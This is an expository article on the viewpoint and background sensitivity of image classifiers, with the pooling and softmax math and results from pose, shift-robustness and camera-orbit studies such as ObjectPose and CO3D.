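# Viewpoint and background sensitivity of image classifiers

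## What changes in the image when an object turns or moves to a new scene

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "mountain bike". Current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of internal numbers called weights. Engineers train a network by running labelled photographs through it and adjusting the weights until its labels mostly match the given ones. The standard list has 1,000 classes and comes from ImageNet, a collection with about 1.2 million training photographs. By 2022, the best networks had overtaken people on new photographs of the same sort, on at least one measure. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, cite networks whose five highest-scoring classes omit the right one less than 2 per cent of the time,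 against 5.1 per cent for an expert human.

Image classifiers can fail on a bus lying on its roof or a bus pasted into a kitchen. A classifier is viewpoint sensitive if its output tends to change when the object turns or the camera moves, and background sensitive if its output tends to change when the surroundings do. The two are hard to separate in ordinary photographs because moving the camera changes both the view of the object and the background behind it.

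### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which is high when the input contains the pattern that the weights pick out. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) summarises the usual view that early layers respond to edges, middle layers to contours and textures, and late layers to objects and scenes. *Zoom In*, an essay on tracing connections between neurons by hand, describes a car detector that draws on detectors for wheels and windows. InceptionV1, a classic vision model, has around 10,000 unique neurons, according to the online journal Distill.

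In a convolutional network (CNN) each neuron's weights form a small filter, and the network slides the filter across the picture, so that one wheel detector works at every location. By the last layers the picture has shrunk to a coarse grid, with a list of activations (a feature vector) at each location. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, writes out what usually comes next. With $N$ locations and feature vectors $h_1, ..., h_N$, the network takes their mean,

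$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i h_i ,$$

and computes a score for each class $k$ from a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot \bar{h} + b_k .$$

The vector $w_k$ works as a prototype of the class: the better the picture's features line up with it, the higher the score. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one,

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)} ,$$

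and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

This arithmetic does not distinguish object locations from background locations. Because the scoring step is linear, $z_k$ equals the average of the scores that each location would get by itself, an identity that Karjauv builds on. If a bicycle covers 12 locations in a 7 × 7 grid, the other 37, which show road, wall and sky, have about three quarters of the weight in the average.

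However, a feature vector at a "background" location may contain much information from the object nearby. Karjauv counted the images in which at least one background location, scored alone, gave the correct class. For MaxViT, a network with transformer layers, the share fell from 90.3 to 37.9 per cent when a mask covered the object. For ResNet-50, a standard CNN, it fell only from 34.5 to 28.7 per cent. So in some networks most of the apparent background evidence comes from the object, though a fair part remains when the object is masked.

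The vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the picture into square patches instead of sliding filters across it. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds a position embedding, a set of learned numbers that represents the patch's place in the picture. Layers of self-attention then let every patch exchange information with every other. An extra vector, the CLS (classification) token, collects information from the patches layer by layer, and in the original design the class scores depend on its final state alone. Learned attention therefore determines how much the background counts, whereas a CNN with average pooling gives each location a fixed share. Some later transformers have gone back to averaging.

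CLIP changes the source of the prototypes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pictures with their accompanying texts. Training pushed the vectors of true pairs together and those of false pairs apart. To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a bicycle" for every class, and the text encoder turns each phrase into a vector $w_k$. With $x$ as the picture's vector, *Knowledge-Aware Prompt Tuning for Generalizable Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the probability as

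$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, w_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, w_j)/\tau)} ,$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The procedure is "zero-shot" because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. It is still a softmax over similarities to prototypes, and the image encoder still has to turn a strange view into a vector near the right phrase.

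### Pose and projection

Computer graphics gives an exact way to state what turning an object means. A 3D model is a mesh of triangles, and each corner, or vertex, is a point $v$ with three coordinates. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, who searched for poses that fool classifiers, move every vertex by the same rule:

$$v' = R_y R_p R_r v + T .$$

$R_r$, $R_p$ and $R_y$ are the rotation matrices for roll, pitch and yaw, and they act from right to left, with roll first. Applying the same three angles in a different order generally gives a different orientation. $T$ then shifts the rotated object sideways, up or down, and nearer or farther. Six numbers, three angles and three shifts, therefore determine the pose. A yaw by $\theta$ keeps a point's height $y$ the same and moves $(x, y, z)$ to $(x\cos\theta + z\sin\theta,\; y,\; -x\sin\theta + z\cos\theta)$.

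The picture is a flat projection of these points. If a bicycle seen from the side has its wheel hubs one metre apart, a yaw of 60 degrees leaves them half a metre apart in the picture (ignoring perspective), because cos 60° = 0.5. The wheels narrow from circles to ellipses half as wide as they are high. At 90 degrees the front wheel covers the rear one. If the bicycle instead pitches up 90 degrees on its back wheel, the hubs stay the same distance apart and the wheels stay round, because this pitch is an in-plane rotation when seen from the side. For a bicycle seen from the front, the in-plane rotation would be a roll. Yaw, pitch and roll are defined by the object's own axes, so whether each is in-plane or out-of-plane depends on the camera's position.

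An object appears smaller in the image as it moves away from the camera, and when it moves sideways, a slightly different side of it faces the camera. Moving an object in space is therefore not quite the same as shifting its pixels, as Alcorn and colleagues point out.

### Three ways to turn a bicycle

If a bicycle stands in front of a brick wall, an experimenter can rotate the whole picture, rotate the bicycle while the wall stays still, or move the camera around the bicycle. All three are loosely called "changing the view", but they change the pixels in different ways.

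| Operation | Bicycle's outline | Surfaces in view | Background | Bicycle's position in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the whole picture | Turned | Same | Turned with the bicycle | Same |
| Rotate the bicycle in-plane | Turned | Same | Fixed | Unnatural |
| Rotate the bicycle out-of-plane | New shape | Different | Fixed | Often unnatural |
| Orbit the camera | New shape | Different | Another part of the scene | Same |

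Abbas and Deny separated these cases by using a different image set for each. For whole-image rotation, they cropped the image to a circle and filled the corners with grey so that cut-off borders would not affect the result. For in-plane rotation, they turned the object and kept the background upright. In another set, they turned only the background and kept the object upright, which isolates the effect of a tilted background.

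Moving the camera around an object needs the most care, because it can change more than the object's pose. On a plain background, with the lights fixed to the camera, walking around a bicycle gives the same pictures as turning the bicycle on a turntable, since only relative pose matters. In a real street, the background also changes, from a brick wall to parked cars to a shop window, and things may come between the camera and the bicycle. *Equivariant Volumetric Grasping* (2025), a robotics paper whose tests include moving a depth camera around a table of objects, notes that visibility and occlusion in its own experiment change with the viewing direction, so the test measures general robustness and cannot isolate the response to rotation.

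### Why the label may change

One cause of a changed label is that the surfaces that identify the object are hidden. Abbas and Deny mention a hammerhead shark at an angle that hides the hammer, and a jeep seen from below, which could be any sort of car. The extreme case is the accidental view, such as a painting seen edge-on. An error on such images is weak evidence against the network, because they don't show enough to identify the object.

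In other pictures, the identifying parts are clearly visible but the viewpoint is rare. Photographers usually take buses upright, from the front or the side, so collections of photographs contain few other views. To check whether misclassified poses were missing from the training data, Alcorn and colleagues took renders in those poses and retrieved the five most similar photographs from the roughly 1,300 training images of the same class. None looked like the renders. This fits the explanation that classifiers fail on views that are rare in training, but does not settle it. The search measured similarity with the features of AlexNet, an older classifier that mislabels almost all such poses, so it could have missed an upside-down bus in the training set.

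These two causes are easy to confuse. Abbas and Deny report that the best of their 38 networks misclassified a bicycle as a unicycle in many poses. They class this error as brittleness compared with human vision, although a bicycle seen end-on shows little more than one wheel, which would make the mistake understandable. They based such judgments on visual inspection and call for a proper comparison with people.

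If a street and wall contributed to the score for "bicycle", moving the bicycle to a new scene removes that contribution and may add evidence for another class. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) reports that accuracy falls by about 12 to 16 percentage points when objects are placed on a black, white or noise background instead of their own. When the object was removed and the hole filled in, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class in 13.3 per cent of pictures on average, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing among 1,000 classes. ImageNet-9, a test set of swapped backgrounds, is designed to measure how much the background contributes.

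A single step of an orbiting camera can introduce all of these causes at once. Using a plain background removes the effect of the scene, and human viewers can show whether the class is still recognisable. Rarity is the hardest cause to establish because doing so requires knowing what the training data contain.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let $\Phi$ be a network or some part of it, $x$ a picture, and $T_g$ a transformation of the picture, such as a shift or a rotation by some amount $g$. Following *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023), $\Phi$ is equivariant if

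$$\Phi(T_g x) = T'_g \Phi(x)$$

for every $g$, where $T'_g$ is a matching transformation of the output. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ does nothing:

$$\Phi(T_g x) = \Phi(x) .$$

When a bicycle moves to the right in the picture, a wheel detector is equivariant to shifts if its activations also move to the right in the feature grid, and the label is invariant if it stays "bicycle". *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) argues against invariance throughout the network because invariant features can't be used to determine whether the parts are in the right spatial arrangement. A network that relied on such features could not distinguish a bicycle from a heap of two wheels and a frame.

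Convolution is equivariant to shifts, but only approximately in practice, because images have edges and corners, as *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) notes. The vision transformer has less of this equivariance by design and must learn most spatial relations from data. Neither architecture, in its standard form, is equivariant to rotation.

The formulas do not apply directly to out-of-plane rotation, because no operation on the pixels of a bicycle's side view can reveal the front of the bicycle. Viewpoint invariance therefore has to be defined in terms of the object. If $R(w)$ is the picture of the object in pose $w$ and $f$ is the classifier, it means that $f(R(w))$ gives the same class for every $w$. Hidden surfaces make this impossible to satisfy fully. It also matters which output must stay the same, because a label can remain unchanged while its probability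 drops from 0.9 to 0.4 and the neuron activations behind it change even more.

Psychologists also apply the term "viewpoint invariance" to human perception. Oxford University Press' *Viewpoint Effects*, a teaching page on perception, defines it as the identity of an object remaining constant across views, and gives two accounts of how it works. In the first, the brain stores a viewpoint-free description of an object's parts and their arrangement. In the second, it stores particular views and matches new ones to them, which takes time. In a typical experiment with 24 participants, people took longer to match two views of a novel object when the views were further apart, so people can identify an object consistently even when the process they use varies with the view.

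### Test pictures and scores

Photographs show real objects, but an object's pose tends to vary with other things in the image. An overturned bus, for example, tends to lie at the scene of an accident. CO3D, a collection of about 19,000 video sequences according to *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), helps because contributors filmed household and street objects while walking around them. But they did not turn the objects upside down, and the labels do not always match ImageNet's, so Abbas and Deny had to remove sofas from the "bench" category by hand.

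Renders of 3D models give full control of pose, light and background, but they differ from photographs. Alcorn and colleagues kept the 30 best of about 100 purchased models. The classifier Inception-v3 was right on 83.23 per cent of ordinary views of these models, against 77.45 per cent of ImageNet photographs, so poor rendering is unlikely to explain a collapse in other poses. Some difference remained, since the top labels agreed in only 71.43 per cent of 56 pairs of a photograph and a render in matching pose. Abbas and Deny kept 17 of roughly 30 objects, those that ResNet-50 classified with at least 90 per cent accuracy when upright. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of pose, but it means that the size of the later drop in accuracy applies to objects that the classifier recognised well when upright.

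Composites let an experimenter put any object in any scene. Bersch and colleagues cut objects from ImageNet photographs using existing masks and filled the holes with an inpainting program under human supervision, which gave them 1,137 empty scenes and about 14 million possible combinations. Pasting leaves traces such as hard edges, wrong sizes and odd placement, so they warn against attributing the whole gap between an original photograph and a composite to context. Comparing composites with each other is safer, and their main trend in those comparisons held when they controlled for placement, scale and visible edges. A blank background is not neutral either, because it is itself unusual. For such images, the test-time canonicalization work switched to a version of CLIP fine-tuned on background-free pictures.

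Accuracy scores also require caution because they depend on which answers count as correct. Karjauv lists three figures for ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet photographs: 80.3 per cent for top-1 accuracy, 95.1 per cent when the right class need only be among the top five answers, and 86.1 per cent when the top answer may match any label that human re-annotators accepted.

The difference is larger still between 1,000-way accuracy and the two-choice tests common in studies of people. Chance accuracy is 0.1 per cent with 1,000 choices and 50 per cent with two, so someone who recognises 60 per cent of the pictures and guesses the rest could score 80 per cent on a two-choice test. Correcting for chance is not enough, because the wrong answers available also differ. Suppose a network scores an end-on mountain bike at 5 for "unicycle", 4 for "mountain bike" and −1 for "teapot". It is wrong in the 1,000-way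 test. If the only choices are mountain bike and teapot, it gives the right answer a probability above 0.99, but if they are mountain bike and unicycle, that probability is only 0.27. A fair comparison of people and models has to give both the same pictures and the same alternatives.

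## How predictions change when the object is rotated

Classifiers lose accuracy when an object turns away from its canonical view. Estimates of the loss range from about 5 percentage points to almost total failure, and much of that variation comes from the choice of poses tested.

### Random poses of 30 objects

The largest estimate comes from Alcorn and colleagues, who tested Inception-v3, a CNN from Google, on their 30 rendered objects. Twenty were vehicles, and the other ten included a traffic light, a park bench and an umbrella. Each object appeared on a plain background in the average colour of ImageNet photographs, so scenery could not affect the prediction. For each object, a program rendered a million random poses at each of three lighting levels. It drew the three rotation angles from the full circle, the depth from a fixed range, and the sideways and vertical shifts from the values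 that kept the object's centre inside the frame.

The network scored 83.23 per cent on common views of the same objects, upright and at 30-degree steps of yaw. The median score across objects was 3.09 per cent on the random poses. The jeep had the lowest score, 0.29 per cent, and the umbrella the highest, 49.88 per cent. Lighting explains little of the drop, since the median gap in score between an object's best and worst lighting levels was only 2.29 percentage points.

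Error rates on random poses were 4, 4 and 5 per cent for three footballs, 47 per cent for a volleyball and 48 per cent for a ping-pong ball. Many of the wrong labels for the volleyball and ping-pong ball were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball. A ball looks much the same from every side, so these results suggest that most of the errors on the other objects occur because their appearance changes when they are rotated. Alcorn and colleagues leave open whether the footballs had low error rates because of their black and white pattern or because the training photographs of them were more varied.

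The wrong answers covered 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With three million renders per object, even very rare errors could appear, so the count of confident errors is more informative. Wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.7 covered 797 classes, with a median of 240 classes per object. Most errors were less confident, with a typical probability of 0.21, compared with 0.41 for right answers. Alcorn and colleagues could also steer the errors by taking the 50 most frequent wrong labels for each object and adjusting the pose in small steps to raise the probability of a chosen label. The median success rate was 92 per cent.

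AlexNet and ResNet-50 were tested on 1,350 renders per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9, to see whether they fail on the same poses. AlexNet got a median of 99.9 per cent of them wrong and ResNet-50 99.4 per cent. The AlexNet figure is weaker evidence of shared failure than it looks, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67 per cent of random poses of these objects anyway. The models also usually gave different wrong answers. AlexNet's answer matched Inception-v3's in 10.1 per cent of cases, and ResNet-50's did in 27.7 per cent.

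YOLOv3 finds and labels objects in a scene, and it was trained on a different photograph collection from Inception-v3. The test on YOLOv3 had a better control because it used only the 13 objects that the model recognised well in common views. YOLOv3 was right on 81.03 per cent of the random poses that Inception-v3 classified correctly and on 24.5 per cent of those that Inception-v3 got wrong. Some poses are therefore hard for both models, even though their training data and tasks differ.

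### Why 3.09 per cent is not everyday accuracy

People rarely see objects in poses spread evenly across all possible angles. If a test draws pitch and roll each evenly from 360 degrees, only about 0.3 per cent of samples come within 10 degrees of upright on both. A network that recognised every upright view and nothing else would score below 1 per cent on this test.

Drawing the three angles separately does not sample orientations evenly. The object's nose is within 30 degrees of straight up or straight down in a third of the samples, compared with 13 per cent if every orientation were equally likely.

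Distance lowers the score further. The common views lay 4, 6 and 8 units from the camera, while the random depths spanned 28 units, and an object twice as far away appears half as wide. Correct answers clustered at poses close to the camera. But at very close poses, much of the object could lie outside the frame, because only its centre had to stay inside. A person would probably misidentify some of these pictures too.

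The failures also occur in real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rendered a similar object in the pose shown in each. The network also misclassified 98.3 per cent of the renders based on photographs with unusual views. It classified about 45 per cent of the renders correctly when the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, which suggests that something other than pose had caused many of the errors on those photographs. The test cannot measure how common such failures are, because it included only photographs that the network had misclassified.

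### Small turns and small shifts

A classifier can mislabel an object even when the object is not upside down. Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses per object and changed one of the six pose parameters at a time, trying 100 random values for each.

| Parameter changed | New values that caused an error | Typical smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
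| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

The right-hand column gives medians. For each starting pose, the researchers recorded the smallest change that caused an error, then took the median over poses and again over objects. The turn needed to cause an error was therefore smaller than the listed value for many poses and larger for many others. The starting poses came from the random search and were often already unusual, so the table does not show that an ordinary front view of a bus is misclassified after a turn of 8 degrees.

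Rotating the whole photograph is a simpler way to test small changes. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 24 pixels, a little under a tenth of the picture's width. In one test, each photograph received a single random change. In the other, each was tested on a grid of up to 775 combinations of rotation and shift, and the network was counted as correct only if it classified every version correctly.

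| Change to the photograph | Accuracy, random change | Accuracy, worst change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.96% | 75.96% |
| Shift | 73.24% | 60.42% |
| Rotation | 67.90% | 44.98% |
| Rotation and shift | 63.39% | 31.42% |

A random tilt and shift lowered accuracy by about 13 points, while a search for the worst combination lowered it by about 45. The angles that fooled the network did not form one continuous range, so it could classify a photograph correctly at a large tilt and misclassify it at a smaller one. Losing the corners of the photograph did not cause the drop in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole photograph in the frame, on a network trained with such borders, and random tilts and shifts lowered accuracy even more, from 73.60 to 46.59 per cent.

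Adding random rotations and shifts to the training pictures raised accuracy under the worst change only from 31.42 to 32.90 per cent, and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 10 points. Training on the hardest of ten random changes to each picture raised accuracy under the worst change to 52.76 per cent, with no loss on unaltered photographs.

Even a one-pixel shift can change a classifier's top prediction. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six CNNs on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they cropped the photographs as in training and moved the crop by one pixel, the top prediction changed in about 5 to 14 per cent of cases, depending on the network. When they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black canvas and moved it by one pixel, the prediction changed in almost 30 per cent of cases for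 some networks.

This is surprising because convolution is nearly equivariant to shifts. Let $r(x)$ be a detector's response at location $x$. If the network kept the response at every location, the total $\sum_x r(x)$ would stay the same after a shift, and so would the average that goes into the class scores. But most CNNs save computation by keeping only some locations, often every second one, at several stages. If a wheel detector responds at exactly one pixel and the network keeps that pixel, the total is 1. If the wheel then moves by one pixel, the total drops to 0. In Inception-ResNet-v2, the last layers keep about one location in 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

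Signal processing has a standard remedy, which is to blur before discarding locations. If the response is smooth enough, the discarded values follow from the kept ones,

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i) ,$$

where the $x_i$ are the kept locations and $B$ is a fixed interpolation function. Summing both sides over $x$ shows that the total over the kept locations equals the full total up to a constant, so it too survives a shift.

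The non-linear steps in a network can undo this. In an example by Azulay and Weiss, sampling a blurred response gives the values 4 and 4, and sampling the same response shifted by one pixel gives 1, 6 and 1. Both add up to 8, but setting values below 5 to zero changes the totals to 0 and 6. Networks with added blur still changed their answer after a one-pixel shift about 15 per cent of the time on the shrunken pictures.

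Classifiers do learn some stability from training, but mainly for images that resemble their training photographs. Azulay and Weiss found that nearly all ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the dog's face. They measured how typical each test photograph was by its similarity, in a network's features, to its ten nearest training photographs. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least typical, even though the crops followed the same procedure as in training. An overturned bus is atypical in the same sense, so a network may have learned little stability around that view.

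The problem remained in larger models. Shifman and Weiss (2024) report in *Lost in Translation* that a one-pixel shift significantly changed how the leading models of the time represented about 40 per cent of test pictures. A different representation does not always produce a different label, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 30 per cent.

### ObjectPose and the effect of angle

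Abbas and Deny tested rotation under conditions closer to ordinary photographs. In their dataset, ObjectPose, the object stays near the centre at a fixed size and turns about one axis at a time. They used 17 objects, each with three rotations and three backgrounds, two of them suitable scenes and one plain grey. With one image every two degrees, the dataset has 27,540 images. The 1,683 images within 10 degrees of upright served as the baseline. Abbas and Deny left out rotations that produce only ordinary views, such as the yaw of a truck, so the remaining images show how classifiers perform on unusual poses rather than on an average view.

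The 38 networks tested included CNNs, transformers and CLIP, with 22 million to 645 million weights. All of them did worse on the unusual poses, with drops of 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and a mean drop of 29.5. The smallest drop was for Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large CNN trained on 300 million images, many of them labeled by another network.

These networks did far better than the ones Alcorn and colleagues tested on random poses, which failed almost completely. Newer networks are only part of the reason, because ResNet-50 appears in both studies. It scored 93 per cent on the upright ObjectPose images, and no network lost more than 45.5 points on the unusual poses, so it must have recognised at least 47.5 per cent of those. A centred object at a sensible distance, turned about a single axis, is much easier to recognise than an object at a random distance turned about three. Abbas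 and Deny also found that turning objects about three axes at once lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points.

Accuracy fell as the angle grew and was lowest at 90 degrees for out-of-plane rotation. A likely reason is that at 90 degrees the camera faces the roof, the underside or some other side that photographs seldom show, and the outline may look like nothing in the class. After a 180-degree turn about an axis perpendicular to the line of sight, an object seen from far away has its original outline again, but mirrored. Even the best network labelled a tank at 90 degrees "shield" and a cannon "harp" or "guillotine", though it recognised the forklift in all orientations.

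Hidden surfaces explain only part of the drop in accuracy. In-plane rotation hides nothing, yet most networks did only slightly better on it than on out-of-plane rotation. For these networks, the unfamiliar orientation itself seems to cause most of the drop. The best networks handled in-plane rotation well at all angles but did worse on out-of-plane rotation, so hidden or unfamiliar surfaces account for more of their remaining errors.

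The Noisy Student networks were especially robust to rotation of the whole image. Abbas and Deny suggest that this is because the networks' training included random image rotations. Rotating an image cannot reveal a new side of an object, such as the underside of a jeep, and it always turns the background along with the object, so the same networks still lost accuracy when the object was rotated against a fixed background.

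Training-set size was the clearest dividing line between the networks. Those trained on ImageNet's 1 million or so images clustered at the bottom, those trained on 14 million did better, and the best had learned from 300 million or more. But size does not explain everything:

- CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and still did poorly. Unlike the leading networks, it had no further training on the ImageNet classes. Phrases such as "an upside-down forklift" in place of the usual descriptions raised its accuracy slightly.
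- The SWAG networks, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2. Their training used crops and mirror images but no rotations.
- EfficientNet-B7 had the same Noisy Student training with 66 million weights instead of 480 million, and did no better than many networks trained on far fewer pictures.

The 38 networks differ in several ways at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more pictures from the effects of larger networks and different training methods.

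The drop was much smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny tested networks on about 10,000 frames from CO3D's walk-around videos, in ten categories that include bicycle, toaster and banana. They also tested them on photographs of the same categories from ImageNetV2, a newer test set built in the same way as ImageNet. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower on CO3D. Four networks, two of them versions of CLIP, had nearly the same accuracy on both.

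The drop is most likely small because the objects in CO3D mostly stay upright. The two sets also contain different objects, cameras and rooms, so the 5.2 points do not measure the effect of viewpoint alone. This figure is still a better guide than the drop on ObjectPose for an upright object seen from an unexpected side, though ObjectPose is more relevant for an overturned vehicle.

### How far learning from a few views carries

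Alcorn and colleagues tried to reduce errors on rotated objects by training AlexNet on more poses. They added 30 classes to ImageNet, each containing 1,300 renders of one object in poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. After training on the enlarged set, AlexNet's error rate on random poses of the 30 objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent. For seven new objects of the same kinds, such as a different model of school bus, the error rate fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 per cent.

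The network had learned the particular objects but very little about how such objects look when rotated. Alcorn and colleagues suggested that it may have used the grey background to tell the new classes from the old, and then some feature other than shape to tell 30 objects apart. They suspected that many more 3D models would help but had no large collection of good enough quality to test this.

Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the same question while controlling every training view. They generated 10,000 bent wires resembling mangled paperclips, each with eight corners, and treated each wire as a separate class. Very little of a wire is hidden as it turns, so the test isolates the effect of changing projection. They trained a network, usually ResNet-18, on up to 12 views of each wire, all rotated about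 the vertical axis, then tested it on rotations about all three axes.

The classifier's behaviour was compared with three theories of recognition. A system that rebuilds the object in 3D should recognise every view after a few examples. One that only matches flat pictures should recognise views close to a training view, whichever way the object is turned. One that combines training views should recognise all rotations about the axis used in training.

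None of the theories fully fits the results. With one or two training views, the network recognised only nearby views, as flat matching predicts. With three or more, it also recognised views in between that flat matching cannot explain. It failed when the object was rotated about new axes, which rules out a full 3D reconstruction. Combining views comes closest, but it does not explain why, when all the training views lay within 30 degrees of the front, the network did not recognise views outside that range, even after as many as 21 training views. The network recognised views between the training views much more easily than views beyond them. After training at −15 and 15 degrees, it did better at 0 degrees than at 30, although both are 15 degrees from the nearest training view.

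Training on more classes also helped. When Siddiqui and colleagues kept the training views at −60, 0 and 60 degrees but raised the number of paperclips from 10 to 10,000, accuracy improved strongly on views from behind, between 100 and 260 degrees. Choosing among 10,000 answers is harder than choosing among 10, so the network must have learned something about rotation that carried over from one paperclip to another. This supports Alcorn and colleagues' guess that 30 objects were too few, though only for rotations about the trained axis.

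Untextured 3D models of chairs gave similar results, as did random landscape backgrounds and a different CNN. A vision transformer followed the same pattern, except that its training failed with 1,000 classes. Adding in-plane rotations to the training pictures helped with in-plane rotation but not with pitch. Without them, in-plane rotation was slightly harder for the networks than pitch, whereas for most of Abbas and Deny's networks it was slightly easier than out-of-plane rotation. The difference may come from the objects, since nearly all of a wire's parts stay in view however it turns, unlike a truck's.

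The task was to tell one paperclip or chair from thousands of others, which requires finer distinctions than telling chairs from buses. A classifier can often recognize a chair from a leg and a seat without identifying which chair it is. The study is therefore better evidence about how learning generalizes from some views to others than about how often an ordinary classifier will fail.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

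More recent tests still find losses when the viewpoint changes, but on tasks other than classification. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested vision foundation models on segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to each kind of object. Scores typically fell as the test view moved away from the reference views. CLIP and the DINO models, including DINOv3, held up best overall, while SigLIP2 and TIPS lost much more at extreme viewpoints. The ranking of models varied with the object. Scores for stoves stayed almost the same from every angle.

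*Every9D-22M* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of everyday objects in varied orientations, tested whether models can estimate which way an object faces. The best existing foundation model came within 30 degrees of the right orientation less than half the time on the new test set. The paper also found a strong viewpoint bias in earlier datasets. Models trained on a wider range of views did considerably worse on ImageNet3D, an established test, because guesses close to the usual photographic view score well there. A model can therefore score high on such a test and still do poorly on unusual poses.

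Rotation of the whole picture also remains a practical problem. Phones often store a photograph sideways with a tag that records how to turn it for display, and most of the official programs that load pictures into 3D reconstruction models ignore the tag. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) found that sideways photographs worsen the results of five current models, which estimate depth and camera position from several pictures, and that the models' confidence is not a reliable sign of the problem.

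None of these results can be converted into a drop in top-1 accuracy, because a model may outline an object badly or misjudge which way it faces and still name it correctly. Abbas and Deny's range of 14.5 to 45.5 points therefore describes networks available by 2022, not those of 2026. Their comparison gives some reason to expect smaller drops from networks trained on more pictures, but CLIP did poorly despite its large training set.

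## How predictions change when the camera orbits the object

When a camera orbits an object in steps of a few degrees, an experimenter can look for places where a single step sharply changes a model's output. There are few such places, but accuracy is much lower there than elsewhere. A search that deliberately selects viewpoints where the model makes errors finds many more of these places.

### How to sample an orbit

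*Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares nine vision foundation models on two sets of orbits. The more controlled set comes from Amazon-Berkeley Objects, a collection of product pictures and 3D models from Amazon's catalogue. Its "Spins" part covers about 8,200 household products in 103 categories, such as sofas, lamps and wall art, with 72 pictures of each product, one every 5 degrees around a full circle.

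Michalkiewicz and colleagues call these pictures renderings, but Amazon describes them as turntable photographs. *ABO* (2021), the paper that introduced the collection, also counts them separately from its 3D models. Amazon lists 586,584 pictures in 8,209 sequences, each with either 24 or 72 pictures. For those totals to be right, 93 sequences must have 24 pictures, taken 15 degrees apart.

The other set is CO3D, whose walk-around videos supply 1.5 million frames in 50 categories. The background changes along the orbit, some frames are blurred, and other objects sometimes block the view. The objects in both sets mostly stand upright, so neither set provides much evidence about how classifiers handle undersides.

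Of the nine models, CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, while DINO, DINOv2 and MAE learned from images without labels. ConvNeXt and DeiT III learned to classify ImageNet images. DreamSim learned from people's judgments of visual similarity, and the ninth model is a vision transformer trained with sharpness-aware minimization.

### The instability score

Let $f(v)$ be the feature vector that a model outputs for the picture from viewpoint $v$, and let $N(v)$ be the set of sampled viewpoints within a chosen distance of $v$. Michalkiewicz and colleagues define the instability score as the mean feature distance between a view and its neighbours:

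$$\mathrm{ins}(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} d\big(f(v), f(u)\big) .$$

The distance $d$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose a painting stands on the turntable and the camera sees it edge-on at 90 degrees. The neighbouring images are those at 85 and 95 degrees. If their cosine similarities to the 90-degree image are 0.62 and 0.58, their distances from it are 0.38 and 0.42, and the score is the mean distance, 0.40. The table compares this view with two others. All the numbers are invented.

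| View | Distance to the view 5° before | Distance to the view 5° after | Instability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| 85° | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 90° (edge-on) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.20, the views at 85 and 90 degrees both count as unstable. The 85-degree view still shows the front of the painting at a slant, and its score is high only because it is next to the edge-on view.

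In the study, the threshold is the 97th percentile of the scores, calculated separately for each model and set of pictures. About 3 per cent of views therefore count as unstable, or roughly two of the 72 on an average turntable orbit. Because this number is the same for every model, it cannot be used to tell which model is steadier.

The score is also computed without labels. A model whose features hardly change as the camera circles an object may give the same wrong answer from every side.

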